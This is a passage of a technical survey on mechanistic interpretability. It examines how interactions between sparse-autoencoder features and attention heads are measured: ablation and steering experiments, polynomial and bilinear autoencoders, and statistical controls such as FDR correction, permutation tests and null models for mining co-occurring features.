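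Steering means adding a feature's direction to the activation to change the model's behaviour. Ma and colleagues took 16 published steering directions for Llama-3.1 8B, each for a different layer, and tried 1,024 combinations of them on 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subjects. Here the additive formula, which uses only the directions' separate effects, predicted the outcome poorly. It left 64% of the variance unexplained and had a rank fidelity of 0.5874. Adding terms for pairs of directions to the formula lowered the unexplained share to 39% and raised the rank fidelity to 0.7790.

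Added directions appeared to interact and existing features did not, but this difference may arise because the steering experiment measured accuracy instead of logits. Suppose the correct answer leads by 1 logit and two directions each reduce the lead by 0.6. Either one alone leaves the answer correct, but both together make it wrong. The effects add exactly in logits, yet the whole drop in accuracy comes from their interaction. The steering experiment also spread the directions over 16 layers, so each one could change how the model processed the next.

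The pairwise advantage also varied by subject. Rank fidelity improved in 10 of the 14, most in chemistry (from 0.32 to 0.71), but fell in law (from 0.51 to 0.42). With only 100 questions per subject, a formula with 137 coefficients can easily fit peculiarities of the sampled combinations.

The effects of steering two features can be almost perfectly additive when measured on a continuous scale. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated sentences that vary in voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and steered two features at a time in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They raised each feature to five times its maximum activation and used classifiers on the last layer to measure the log odds of each concept. The sum of the separate changes explained 93–100% of the variance in the joint change. The test paired a feature for the measured concept with an unrelated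 feature, so a single large effect could account for much of this agreement.

They also trained SAEs on text where two concepts had a correlation of 0.1 or 0.9, and found the effects additive in both cases. But they changed only the SAE's training text, not the language model. If frequent combinations lead to interactions, they do so while the language model is learning, so this experiment could not test whether co-occurrence creates them.

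### Backups that single removals miss

The clearest examples of strong interactions are between attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Earlier work had identified three heads that copy the correct name to the output and eight backup heads that take over when those three are missing. In the intact model, the logit for "Mary" is 2.57 higher than the logit for "John".

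| Heads removed | Sum of the drops from single removals | Drop from joint removal |
|---|---:|---:|
| 3 primary | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backup | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all 11 heads did almost twice the damage predicted by summing the effects of removing each head alone, while for a random set of 11 heads the sum was roughly correct. The interaction between the primary heads as one group and the backup heads as another is $2.57 - 2.27 - 2.29 + 1.27 = -0.72$. The negative sign indicates redundancy, since either group can perform much of the other's function. A positive interaction is called synergy.

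Gong and colleagues find backup heads by removing each candidate head twice, once from the intact model and once after removing the primary heads. They rank the candidates by how much larger their effect is in the second case. The change in a head's effect equals the sum of its interactions with every subset of the primary heads, so the subsets don't need to be tested one by one. The same procedure would work for a mined itemset. If 64 features are active on a token and the itemset contains three of them, measuring how removing the itemset changes the effect of each of the other 61 takes 124 model runs.

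Even an experiment on a single component can include interactions. In activation patching, researchers replace a component's activation with its value from another prompt. They can put the altered value into the original run or the original value into the altered run. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that the two results differ by exactly the interaction between the component and everything that bypasses it. On the name task in GPT-2 Medium, the two procedures' rankings of heads had a correlation of only 0.15. In GPT-2 Small, patching all 144 heads did less damage than patching just the 26 heads involved in the task, so the effects of the other heads depend heavily on which other heads are patched.

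Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* that a single signed interaction score conflates redundancy, synergy and each feature's unique contribution, so they estimate the three separately. For SAE features, this could reveal pairs whose average score is near zero because they are redundant in some contexts and synergistic in others.

*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026) studies Geneformer, a model trained on gene activity in single cells. It reports that removing two related SAE features together typically had 0.74 times the sum of their separate effects, and it classifies all 20 pairs as redundant rather than synergistic. That label can mislead, because removing star and coffee together lowers the logit by 4, which is only 0.62 times the sum of their separate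 effects (6.5), even though their interaction is positive.

### Does firing together pick out the right components?

Gong and colleagues also tested whether co-activation could identify the backup heads. Without removing any heads, they ranked each one by how strongly the size of its output correlated with that of the primary heads. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 93% of the time, compared with 94% for their own method and 60% for removing heads one at a time.

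This is some of the best evidence for mining, but co-activation's score partly reflects which layers the backups are in. All eight are in the last three layers, and co-activation tends to rank heads in late layers higher. Among heads in those layers alone, its score drops to 78%, while the removal-based method still scores 91%. The eight heads that co-activation ranked highest included three of the known backups. Removing those eight top-ranked heads along with the primary heads matched the effect of removing the real backups less closely than removing eight random heads did.

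Results from eight other models are also discouraging. Gong and colleagues removed four heads that continue repeated sequences, along with ten more chosen by one method or the other. Averaged over model families, the damage was 2.6 times as large as with ten random heads when the ten were chosen by co-activation, and 4.2 times as large when they were chosen by their separate effects. Co-activation did not beat separate effects in any of the eight models. This comparison measures total damage, which favours heads with large effects of their own, so it does not show which method finds more interactions.

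*Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) comes closer to testing mined groups. Xu recorded how sharply each head focused its attention, marked each value as above or below the head's median, and fitted the Ising model that Bhalla, Fel and colleagues had used on SAE features. Xu then clustered the heads, removed one cluster, and compared the damage with that from removing five random sets of the same size. Removing the mined cluster did more damage in all four tests on Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B.

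OLMoE is a model that sends each token through only some of its parts. Xu first grouped its inputs by the route they took, and the resulting clusters matched known types of heads much better than clusters from random groupings did. But removing the chosen cluster had the opposite effect from before and improved the model's predictions.

Xu's positive results have three weaknesses. Xu used known head types as well as co-activation to choose which cluster to test. In one of the OLMo tests, the intact model predicted the right token on only 1% of examples, so removing heads could barely lower its accuracy. Xu also removed whole clusters, so the results measure how important the clusters are, but not whether the heads within them interact.

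The firing pattern of a single SAE feature is a poor guide to its effects. Mueller and colleagues found that most features track only one of the four concepts studied, but steering them changes several. The effect on the intended concept was typically about 0.3 times the total effect on the others. Guo and colleagues give an example from Gemma-2-9B, which assigns a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish" after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that an observational score ranked first hardly changed this probability, while removing the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. They chose this example after seeing the results, but in every combination of model and task, sets of features chosen by gradients had larger effects on new prompts than sets chosen by correlation.

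### When a removal is a fair test

Measured interactions depend on how much one removes. For two features with activations $z_i$ and $z_j$ and directions $d_i$ and $d_j$, the interaction is

$$I_{ij} = z_i z_j\, d_i^\top \bar{H} d_j ,$$

where $\bar{H}$ contains the second derivatives of the output, averaged over the activations between the four conditions. Vaidyanathan and colleagues derive this for a component and its bypass, and the same algebra applies to two features if the output is smooth. Doubling both activations roughly quadruples the interaction but only doubles the separate effects.

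When Ma and colleagues subtracted only half of each removed contribution, $\mathrm{SAR}_1$ fell in eight of the nine settings they checked, as expected. Pairwise formulas still had better rankings in all nine settings when they removed an average of a quarter of the features instead of half, so the advantage of pairs does not depend on removing half the features.

Steering usually moves the activation further from those produced by normal text. Guo and colleagues found that gradients predict the effect of a small step almost exactly, and nearly always predict the effect's direction correctly for a step as large as a feature's maximum activation. At five times the maximum, the predictions were off by more than half for most features. An interaction measured at that strength may reveal little about how the model processes ordinary sentences.

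They also report that nearly all of a typical steering step lies outside the space spanned by the activations they observed. But they compared each step with at most 11 prompts, and 11 points span no more than ten of the activations' thousands of dimensions, so the result is less alarming than it sounds.

The baseline for a removed feature also matters, as in the Starbucks example. Zero ablation sets the feature's activation to zero, while mean ablation sets it to the average over some reference text. For a typical SAE feature, these baselines are almost the same. If a feature is active on 0.4% of tokens with an average value of 2 when active, its overall mean is 0.008. A dense feature that is active on 90% of tokens, with the same average when active, has an overall mean of 1.8. On a token where the dense feature's activation is 2, zero ablation lowers it by 2 and mean ablation by only 0.2,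 so the measured interaction with another feature could differ by a factor of ten.

Attention heads have no natural off state, so the choice of replacement value matters more for them. Gong and colleagues compared zeros, means, values from other prompts and random values with a realistic spread. Their method ranked backup heads above other heads 94–97% of the time with each of the four, while the rate for removing one head at a time ranged from 60% with zeros to 75% with means. A value from another prompt is realistic on its own, but combining two such values can create an activation that no text would produce.

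Normalisation also makes almost any two components interact a little, because it rescales whatever remains after a removal. When Gong and colleagues held the normalisation factors at their original values, the backups kept about 80% of the growth in their effects, the average growth of the other heads became negative, and the share of correct rankings rose from 94% to 98%. Running an experiment both with and without fixed normalisation factors can help separate specific interactions from this general rescaling.

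### The missing matched test

Ma and colleagues could test only feature pairs that were already active on the same token, so their results can't show whether pairs that often fire together interact more than pairs that rarely do. Testing that would require comparing mined pairs with matched pairs that have lower lift.

A first attempt would need no new model runs, because the pairwise analysis already provides 18,000 pair terms per setting (120 for each of 150 prompts). Someone could look up each pair's lift in a large corpus and check whether it predicts the size of the pair's term. A clear relationship would be informative, even though the individual terms are noisy (each fit estimates 137 coefficients from 256 coalitions) and prompts built from a few templates will activate many of the same pairs.

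A proper test would match pairs on firing rate and activation size, as proposed earlier. Without matching on activation size, frequent pairs could appear to interact more simply because their activations are larger, as the formula for $I_{ij}$ implies. The pairs should also have similar angles between their decoder directions. If two features point in nearly the same direction, their interaction mostly reflects how the output curves along that direction. Duplicates like the five coffee features could therefore make mining look more successful than it is.

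Suppose each feature is active on 1% of tokens. In a million tokens, a mined pair with a lift of 50 occurs 5,000 times and a comparison pair with a lift of 1 occurs 100 times. Both kinds of pair therefore occur naturally on enough tokens to measure the interaction on 50 of them, so the experiment only has to remove features, not add them. With 200 pairs of each kind and four runs per token, the experiment would take 80,000 runs. SPEX needs about half as many runs to analyse a single input with 1,000 players.

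Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on small transformers compiled from hand-written programs, where they know the correct answer. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found no measurable interaction between a component and its bypass in 99 of 129 such models. A mining method could therefore score well or badly on these models for reasons unrelated to interactions.

Removal experiments could not measure interactions between features that never fire together. When only one of the pair fires, adding the other would allow a measurement, but the result might depend on how the model handles unfamiliar activations.

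## Models trained to represent feature interactions

Another approach represents feature interactions as network parameters that are learned during training. The network then has an interaction strength for every pair of features, including pairs that never fire together. Koromilas and colleagues built an SAE of this kind, PolySAE, because an ordinary decoder can only add features together, such as "star" and "coffee".

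### How PolySAE represents a pair

PolySAE keeps the ordinary encoder, so each feature still responds to a single direction in the activation vector. Sixty-four features are active per token. The decoder adds products of two or three feature activations to the usual weighted sum.

Giving every pair its own vector would take far too many parameters. GPT-2 Small's activations have 768 numbers and the dictionary has 16,384 features, so the 134 million pairs would need about 100 billion parameters. PolySAE instead uses 64 modes that all pairs share. Feature $i$ has a weight $U_{ir}$ in mode $r$, and each mode has an output vector $c_r$. With $d_i$ for the ordinary feature directions, the reconstruction is

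$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i d_i + \lambda_2 \sum_r \Big(\sum_i U_{ir} z_i\Big)^2 c_r + \lambda_3 \sum_r \Big(\sum_i U_{ir} z_i\Big)^3 e_r ,$$

where $e_r$ are the output vectors for the cubed terms, and training also sets $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$. If both are zero, PolySAE is an ordinary SAE. The new terms add only about 690,000 parameters, or 3%.

Squaring a sum of feature activations produces terms that multiply one activation by another. Suppose the star and coffee features have activations $s$ and $c$, and each has a weight of 1 in some mode. The mode then contributes $(s+c)^2 = s^2 + c^2 + 2sc$. With activations of 1, this is 4 when both features are active and 1 when only one is, so together they contribute 2 more than the sum of their separate contributions. A second mode can cancel the $s^2$ and $c^2$ terms by giving the features opposite weights and using the opposite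 output direction, since $(s+c)^2 - (s-c)^2 = 4sc$.

The strength of a pair comes from the trained weights alone:

$$B_{ij} = \lambda_2 \Big\| \sum_r U_{ir}\, U_{jr}\, c_r \Big\| .$$

This is the length of the vector that the decoder adds per unit of $z_i z_j$, up to a factor of 2. It leaves out some of the pair's joint effect, because the cubed terms also contain products of two features, such as $s^2c$.

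### Better features, similar reconstruction

Koromilas and colleagues trained PolySAE on four models, using three methods of enforcing sparsity (TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka). They then tested how well a single feature could classify text in six tasks, such as identifying a programming language or the sentiment of a review. The F1 scores below are averages over the tasks and the three methods.

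| Model | F1, ordinary SAE | F1, PolySAE | Gain | Error with TopK, ordinary → PolySAE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-2 Small | 66.2 | 77.9 | 11.7 | 0.52 → 0.55 |
| Pythia-410M | 66.8 | 76.3 | 9.5 | 0.03 → 0.04 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 68.3 | 76.8 | 8.5 | 0.23 → 0.23 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64.5 | 67.8 | 3.3 | 1.59 → 1.65 |

The average gain is about 8 points, but it shrinks as the models get larger. It also shrinks by an average of 2.7 points when the classifier can use five features instead of one.

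These scores are evidence about the features, not the products, because the classifier uses only the encoder's output, which contains no product terms. A more flexible decoder seems to have led the encoder to learn features that better match human categories, which is useful whether or not the pair strengths mean anything.

Lower reconstruction error would be more direct evidence, but the products made little difference to it. To two decimal places, the error rose in seven of the 12 comparisons, fell in three and stayed the same in two. PolySAE can represent anything an ordinary SAE can, so its best possible training error is never higher. The increases must come from imperfect training or from differences between the training and test text. The results don't show that activations contain a large multiplicative part that ordinary SAEs miss.

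### Where the 0.06 comes from

Koromilas and colleagues found a correlation of 0.06 between pair strength and co-occurrence, which is the result most relevant to mining. They used GPT-2 Small with TopK sparsity and a million web documents. They kept the 10,000 features with the largest total activation, which form about 50 million pairs, and compared each pair's strength $B_{ij}$ with $N_{ij}$, the number of tokens on which both features were active. Taken at face value, the correlation means that co-occurrence accounts for less than 0.4% of the variance in strength.

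They argue that the correlation would be high if the product terms merely copied bigram statistics. A bigram is normally a pair of adjacent words, but they counted only features active on the same token.

For comparison, co-occurrence in an ordinary SAE had a correlation of 0.82 with the covariance of feature activations, which is the average of $z_i z_j$ minus the product of their separate averages. A high value is almost guaranteed. Suppose two features are each active on 0.4% of tokens, always with a value of 2, and occur together on 0.1%. The average of $z_i z_j$ is $0.001 \times 4 = 0.004$ and the product of the averages is only 0.00006, so the covariance is essentially the joint count times a constant. $B_{ij}$ is a weight, and doesn't include how often or how strongly the features fire. Multiplying it by the average of $z_i z_j$ would give the pair's typical contribution to the reconstruction,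 which would probably correlate with co-occurrence much more strongly. A fairer baseline would also use the ordinary SAE's weights, for example the similarity of two decoder directions.

The correlation of 0.06 also uses raw counts, not lift. A few pairs of dense features can dominate an ordinary correlation, and selecting features by total activation favours dense features. The result is therefore evidence against ranking pairs by support, at least if one accepts $B_{ij}$ as a measure of interaction. It does not show whether pairs with high lift interact more.

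### Strength without evidence

Koromilas and colleagues read the low correlation as a sign that PolySAE captures composition and not frequency. Shared modes could explain it instead. The 10,000 features have 64 weights each, and these 640,000 weights determine the strengths of 50 million pairs, so most strengths are by-products of weights that were learned for other reasons.

With a single mode, the strength would be a constant times $|U_i U_j|$. If star had a weight of 2, and coffee and "tax" each had a weight of 3, star would be as strongly tied to tax as to coffee, even if star and tax had never occurred together. With 64 modes, the strengths are less constrained, but a feature with large weights will still tend to have many strong partners. The linear part of the decoder uses the same weights $U$, so fitting that part also affects the strengths.

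A product $z_i z_j$ is zero unless both features are active, so a pair that never fires together contributes nothing to the training error through its product. Any strength the pair has comes from the rest of the network. That strength may still be correct, since a network that has learned how "coffee" combines with several company names might correctly predict its effect with a new one. But training provides the least direct evidence for pairs with high strength and low co-occurrence, which Koromilas and colleagues single out as the most interesting.

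The amount of evidence depends on the pair. An average pair in a dictionary of this size occurs about 4,500 times in the 300 million training tokens, so a pair well below the average may still have had hundreds of examples. A simple check would be to predict $B_{ij}$ from one number per feature. If the prediction were accurate, the strengths would contain little information about specific pairs.

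When two features always occur together, reconstruction may be unable to tell their product from a linear term. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), it also cannot reliably separate the features themselves without further assumptions.

### From Starbucks to Investing.com

For pairs in the top fifth by strength, Koromilas and colleagues looked up texts in which both features are active. For example, a feature for "star" and one for "coffee" and "tea" are both active on the word "Starbucks" in a sentence about beer with espresso. The ordinary SAE's most relevant feature on that word was one for Apple and Google. In other pairs, a feature for "economic" is active with one for "Times" and "magazine" on "Economist", and a feature for "diet" and "fitness" is active with one for "train" and "rail" in a text about weight training.

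Some published examples are less convincing. One pairs a feature for "gun" with a feature for "bound" and "ice", on the word "gun" in a report about gun owners. To look beyond selected examples, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini rate how well the texts matched the combined meaning of the two features. Of about 70,000 pairs with non-negligible strength, 12% scored above 0.9. The paper reports no score for weak pairs that occur together equally often, so we can't tell whether the high scores are related to strength.

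For triples, they started from strong pairs that rarely occur together, found the tokens where both features were active, and scored every other active feature with the cubed terms. After filtering out features for very common words, they kept the highest-scoring third feature. In one triple, features for the ending "-ing", the stock market and investment are all active on "Investing.com". In another, features for armies, Israel and "IDF" are all active on the word "IDF", but the "IDF" feature already represents the supposed combination. As in Apriori, building triples from strong pairs also misses any triple whose pairs are weak.

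### A steering test without the product

Koromilas and colleagues also tried to steer GPT-2 towards 27 combined concepts, using 12 prompts for each. They added a multiple of $d_i + d_j$ to the activation after every token and recorded how highly the model ranked the target word. PolySAE's directions improved the rank in 230 of 324 cases and worsened it in three. Their average result was better than that of an ordinary SAE's directions for 21 of the 27 concepts.

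For a prompt about a controversial cross-border pipeline, steering with features for Canada and oil produced "Keystone XL". The ordinary SAE's directions produced "Trans Mountain", another Canadian oil pipeline.

The experiment steers with $d_i + d_j$, the sum of two ordinary feature directions, although the paper describes this as steering with learned interaction directions. The experiment shows that PolySAE's individual features are good steering directions, but it does not use the vector that PolySAE learned for the pair's product. Measuring an interaction would require adding each direction alone as well as both together. Adding the vector learned for the product would test the product term directly.

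### Reconstruction and behaviour

Even a perfectly learned product term would describe how the activation depends on the features, not how later layers use that activation. Ma and colleagues point out that work on polynomial SAEs does not establish whether features combine in their effects on the model's behaviour once their contributions pass through the rest of the model.

Let $p$ be the vector that the decoder adds per unit of $sc$, ignoring the cubed terms, and suppose the later layers compute a plain weighted sum $w \cdot x$. If an experimenter removes features by setting their activations to zero and decoding again, the interaction between star and coffee is

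$$s\,c\,(w \cdot p) .$$

The interaction can be zero however long $p$ is, because $w$ may be perpendicular to $p$. If the experimenter instead subtracts only $s\,d_{\text{star}}$ and $c\,d_{\text{coffee}}$, as in an ordinary ablation, $p$ remains and the interaction is always zero. In the earlier Starbucks example, the later neuron produced an interaction of 2.5 even though the decoder contained no product.

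Product terms may also compensate for quirks of the SAE. For example, the day-of-the-week and leading-space features activate more weakly when they fire together, and a decoder with products can correct for this. The weakening may reflect how the encoder divides the activation rather than how the model combines meanings.

There is still some reason to expect a connection, because earlier layers are more likely to write an extra vector for "Starbucks" if later layers use it. But whether later layers do use it has to be tested, and the results can be surprising even for single features. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) compared SAE features with known true features and found that an SAE feature that never fires for a true feature can still steer it with high specificity.

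In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) used weights to predict which token each feature promotes, then removed the feature and measured the change in that token's logit. For comparison, they removed another feature of matched size that was active at the same position but had no coherent set of predicted tokens. Removing the original feature had the larger effect in 88–100% of cases, depending on the model and layer. A similar test for PolySAE would compare a strong pair's vector with one of equal size from a weak pair.

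### Products inside the language model

The gap between reconstruction and behaviour narrows if the language model itself computes with products. In many recent transformers, an MLP multiplies two linear functions of its input, after passing one of them through a nonlinear function. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, drop that function, leaving a bilinear layer:

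$$g(x) = (Wx) \odot (Vx) ,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. Every output is then a weighted sum of products of two inputs. With one SAE before the layer and another after it, multiplying the weights together gives a number for how much features $i$ and $j$ jointly activate output feature $k$. This number describes the layer's own computation and requires no text to calculate, though training the SAEs does.

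Pearce and colleagues give a hand-picked example from a six-layer model trained on children's stories. One output feature is active on negations such as "not" and "never" and promotes positive words such as "good". Its largest weights resemble a logical AND, because features for negation and features that promote negative words have a strong positive effect together but almost none alone. An approximation using only two directions in the layer's input had a correlation of 0.66 with the output feature's activation.

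This is a more direct measure of interaction than PolySAE's, and comparing these weights with lift would be a better test of mining than the correlation of 0.06. But it covers only one layer at a time and requires a model with bilinear layers. In Pearce and colleagues' tests, such models matched ordinary ones when trained for the same time and did slightly worse when trained on the same amount of data.

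In *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, Dooms and Gauderis (2025) instead use products in an autoencoder, which can be trained on existing models. It reconstructs the table $xx^\top$ of all products between the activation's coordinates, and each of its features is a quadratic function of the activation. PolySAE multiplies SAE features, whereas this autoencoder multiplies coordinates, so one feature can represent a whole region or curve. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues needed an Ising model of joint firing to group the features that cover such a curve, but the bilinear autoencoder can learn the group as a single feature during training.

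The weights are easy to analyse but not unique. In *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders that differed only in how strongly training encouraged sparsity. Individual features agreed by only 15–50%, while the overall spaces they covered agreed by more than 90% at similar levels of sparsity. A list of interactions read from one autoencoder could therefore look quite different from a list read from another. Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues leave causal ablation to future work.

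### Identity and integration

Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, proposes that a model's activations encode both which concepts are present (identity) and how they combine (integration). To capture both, he trains an SAE together with a second component that receives the SAE's features. Part of this component is linear. The other part gives each feature $i$ a list of 300 numbers, $v_i$, and computes

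$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\Big(\sum_i v_i z_i\Big)^2 - \sum_i (v_i z_i)^2\Big] = \sum_{i<j} v_i v_j\, z_i z_j ,$$

with the squares taken entry by entry. Subtracting the squares leaves only products of different features, which PolySAE's decoder does not guarantee. Training it on layer 16 of OpenLLaMA-3B reduced the reconstruction error by 41.3% compared with an SAE alone.

Most of this gain comes from the linear part, so it is not evidence of interaction. Claflin replaced the model's activations with the reconstructions and measured the excess change in its predictions. The linear part alone reduced this excess by 50.9%, the product part alone by 8.6%, and both together by 51.9%, so adding the products to the linear part gained one percentage point. Claflin suggests that a much larger SAE might learn some of the linear combinations as ordinary features.

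Unlike most studies that learn interactions, Claflin's also included a behavioural test. It used an earlier version of his method, which trained the SAE first and the second component afterwards. Claflin applied another SAE to the second component's output, which gave 7,500 integration features, and chose the one whose activation varied most between texts that were formal or informal and emotional or neutral. He then clamped this feature at several values and recorded how the logits of formal, casual, emotional and neutral words changed. The effects of formality and emotion were not additive ($p = 0.027$), while clamping the linear part produced no such interaction.

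The design resembles the four-output comparison, but its two factors are kinds of text and vocabulary, not the presence of two SAE features. It shows that the effect of one integration feature depends on a combination of formality and emotion, but not that the SAE's formality and emotion features interact when an experimenter removes them. The $p$-value was also similar (0.026 to 0.040) at the three settings reported in detail, even though those settings ranged from −4 to 4 times the feature's activation.

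## Controlling false discoveries

Claflin's p-value of 0.027 is the probability of a result at least that extreme if formality and emotion had purely additive effects. A value that low is some evidence of an interaction when it comes from a single planned test, but mining tests millions of patterns. Suppose a dictionary has 16,384 independent features, each active on one token in 1,000. In a million tokens, a pair is active together once on average, and five or more times with probability 0.00366. There are 134,209,536 pairs, so about 491,000 will reach a lift of 5 by chance. Triples are worse, because about 366,000 will occur at least twice by chance, each with a lift of 2,000 or more.

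### Correcting for the number of tests

The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the probability of any false discovery below 5%, a pair is accepted only if its p-value is below 0.05/134,209,536, or $3.7 \times 10^{-10}$. In the example, a pair needs at least 13 joint activations to meet this threshold.

That standard is stricter than a list of candidates needs. Someone who will test each pair by ablation anyway can tolerate a few false ones, as long as they know roughly how many to expect. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure therefore controls the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of reported findings that are false. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

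$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k\,q}{m} ,$$

and reports the first $k$ patterns, where $q$ is the target FDR. Suppose 20,000 pairs have at least 8 joint activations. Chance alone would produce about 1,375 such pairs, or 7% of the list, so the procedure accepts all 20,000 at a target of 10%. Lowering the bar to 7 joint activations would let in about 11,000 chance pairs, which is acceptable only if the list grows to more than 110,000.

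The guarantee holds when the p-values are independent or positively dependent. Pairs that share a feature have dependent p-values, and the dependence is not always positive. The Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure makes no assumption about dependence, as Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2024) note in *Error-controlled non-additive interaction discovery in machine learning models*. It is stricter because it divides the target by $1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1m$, which is about 19 for all the pairs in this dictionary.

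*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) applies FDR control to the behaviour of whole models. Its null hypothesis is that the model lacks a given behaviour, and it counts a rejection as a discovery.

These corrections deal only with chance associations. Star and coffee really do occur together, so their association would pass any of the corrections. An apparent interaction produced by a hidden "Starbucks" feature would pass too.

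### Patterns that could never pass

Some patterns are so rare that no result could make them significant. Suppose a model labels 4,000 reviews, half of them positive, and we mine for itemsets associated with the positive label. An itemset that occurs in 10 reviews has its lowest possible p-value, about $1/2^{10}$ or 0.001, when all 10 are positive. *Finite Resources False Discovery Rate Control in Structured Hypothesis Spaces* (2026) gives a real example with six comparisons per prompt. The lowest possible p-value in that example is 1/7, so Benjamini-Hochberg can never yield a discovery at a target false discovery rate of 5% or 10%.

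The statistician Tarone proposed leaving such hypotheses out of the count. If 10 million itemsets occur in the reviews, Bonferroni's threshold is $5 \times 10^{-9}$, which only itemsets in at least 28 reviews could reach. Now suppose that just 20,000 itemsets occur in 19 reviews or more. Correcting for those 20,000 gives a threshold of $2.5 \times 10^{-6}$, which no itemset in fewer than 19 reviews could reach. The miner can therefore ignore the rest and use a threshold 500 times looser, with the same guarantee. Apriori can prune the untestable itemsets as it goes, just as it prunes infrequent ones. LAMP, the best-known miner of this kind, in effect uses this correction to set the minimum support.

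### Shuffling the labels

LAMP still treats every remaining itemset as a separate test. The five coffee features found in a single SAE would count as five tests, although they amount to little more than one. Westfall-Young permutation accounts for this overlap. It shuffles the labels among the transactions, which breaks any link between labels and features but preserves the links among features. It then mines the shuffled table, records the smallest p-value of any pattern, and repeats the whole process 1,000 to 10,000 times. If 5% of the shuffled tables have a smallest p-value below some threshold, using that threshold on the real table gives a 5% chance of at least one false discovery.

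Comparing each pattern only with its own shuffled values would take far longer. A permutation p-value from $B$ shuffles can't fall below $1/(B+1)$, so meeting the Bonferroni threshold for all 134 million pairs would take about 2.7 billion shuffles.

Mining thousands of shuffled tables is slow, but the few-shot method in *Efficient Discovery of Significant Patterns with Few-Shot Resampling* needs only ten. It scores each pattern by the difference between how often it occurs with the label and how often it would if the two were independent, rather than by a p-value. For each table, the method draws a new random label for every transaction and finds the largest difference. It then averages the ten results and adds a safety margin derived from probability theory. Ten tables are enough because an average is much easier to estimate than the extreme 5% of a distribution. Westfall-Young relies on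 that extreme, so with only ten shuffles it would miss its 5% target more than half of the time.

The permutation method finished only six of the 12 datasets within ten days. On those six, both methods reported all of the top 5,000 patterns. The few-shot method also finished the other six, including one with 11 million rows that took five days and would have taken the permutation method about a year and a half.

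The safety margin is a problem for SAE features, however. With ten tables and a million tokens, one part of it alone is 0.00047. An itemset's difference can't exceed its support, so an itemset active on fewer than about 470 tokens can't pass, even if it predicts the output perfectly. By the earlier estimate, an average pair of SAE features occurs together only 15 times.

This difficulty did not arise in the study's test on neurons because the patterns were common. The test used 10,000 images of handwritten digits to find neurons in one filter whose activations distinguished 1 and 7, the digits made of straight lines, from the rest. Neurons along a central vertical stroke were significantly active for 1 and 7, and neurons in two rounded areas beside it were significantly inactive. Each pattern involved a single neuron, so the test did not cover combinations of neurons.

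### Null models for SAE data

Shuffling labels works for rules that predict an output, but co-occurrence has no label to shuffle. A null model therefore has to generate artificial tables that match the real one in every way except the associations of interest.

Independence between features is a poor null model because some tokens activate many more features than others. Suppose half of the tokens have 20 active features and half have 100. Two unrelated features will have a lift of 1.44 because both tend to be active on the tokens with 100. If each is active on 1% of a million tokens, they occur together about 144 times instead of 100, which looks highly significant.

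Swap randomisation fixes this. It picks one token where star is active but coffee is not, and another where coffee is active but star is not, then swaps the two features. Each feature keeps its firing count and each token keeps its number of active features. Enough swaps remove most of the original associations. In a Top-K SAE every token keeps exactly $K$ active features, so the null model also includes the competition between features for those $K$ places. *Alice and the Caterpillar* (2025) proposes a stricter version, which also preserves how often features of each frequency appear on tokens with each number of active features.

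Swapping has a weakness on text, because it scatters activations that come in clusters. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each, and two unrelated features are each active on 50 tokens in each of 20 documents. They still occur together once on average. Most such pairs share no document, but those that do often occur together several times. This clustering raises the probability of five or more joint activations from 0.4% to about 6%, and the number of chance pairs from 491,000 to about 8 million.

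Shuffling by document takes each feature separately and moves its whole pattern of activations in one document to another document of the same length. This preserves each feature's count and clustering, but not the number of active features on each token. Swapping only between tokens of the same document preserves both the number of active features on each token and each feature's count in every document. It tests only whether two features are active on the same token more often than their shared topics would explain. This is probably the most useful of the three methods for finding candidates for interaction at a single position.

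A different kind of null model randomises the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found apparent responses to the people's emotions, because the analysis had not corrected for multiple tests. The paper repeats the exercise on a BERT model with random weights and finds several directions in the activations that correlate with the sentiment of film reviews at the uncorrected 5% level. Correcting for multiple tests would remove these correlations, but not effects that are much larger than chance and still no larger than in a random network. The paper also cites findings that SAEs extract apparently interpretable features from untrained transformers.

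An obvious control for mined pairs is to randomise only the layers after the SAE, which leaves every co-occurrence count unchanged. Any interaction that still appears under joint ablation then comes from the architecture, such as its normalisation, rather than anything the model has learned.

### Knockoffs on SAE features

Knockoffs control the FDR without p-values. For each feature, the method creates an artificial copy that has the same relations to all the other features but contains no extra information about the output. It then fits a predictive model to the originals and the copies together, and computes for each feature

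$$W_j = (\text{importance of the feature}) - (\text{importance of its knockoff}) .$$

A feature that tells nothing new about the output is as likely to lose to its copy as to beat it. The number of features with $W_j \le -t$ therefore estimates how many useless features have $W_j \ge t$. The method chooses the smallest $t$ for which

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q .$$

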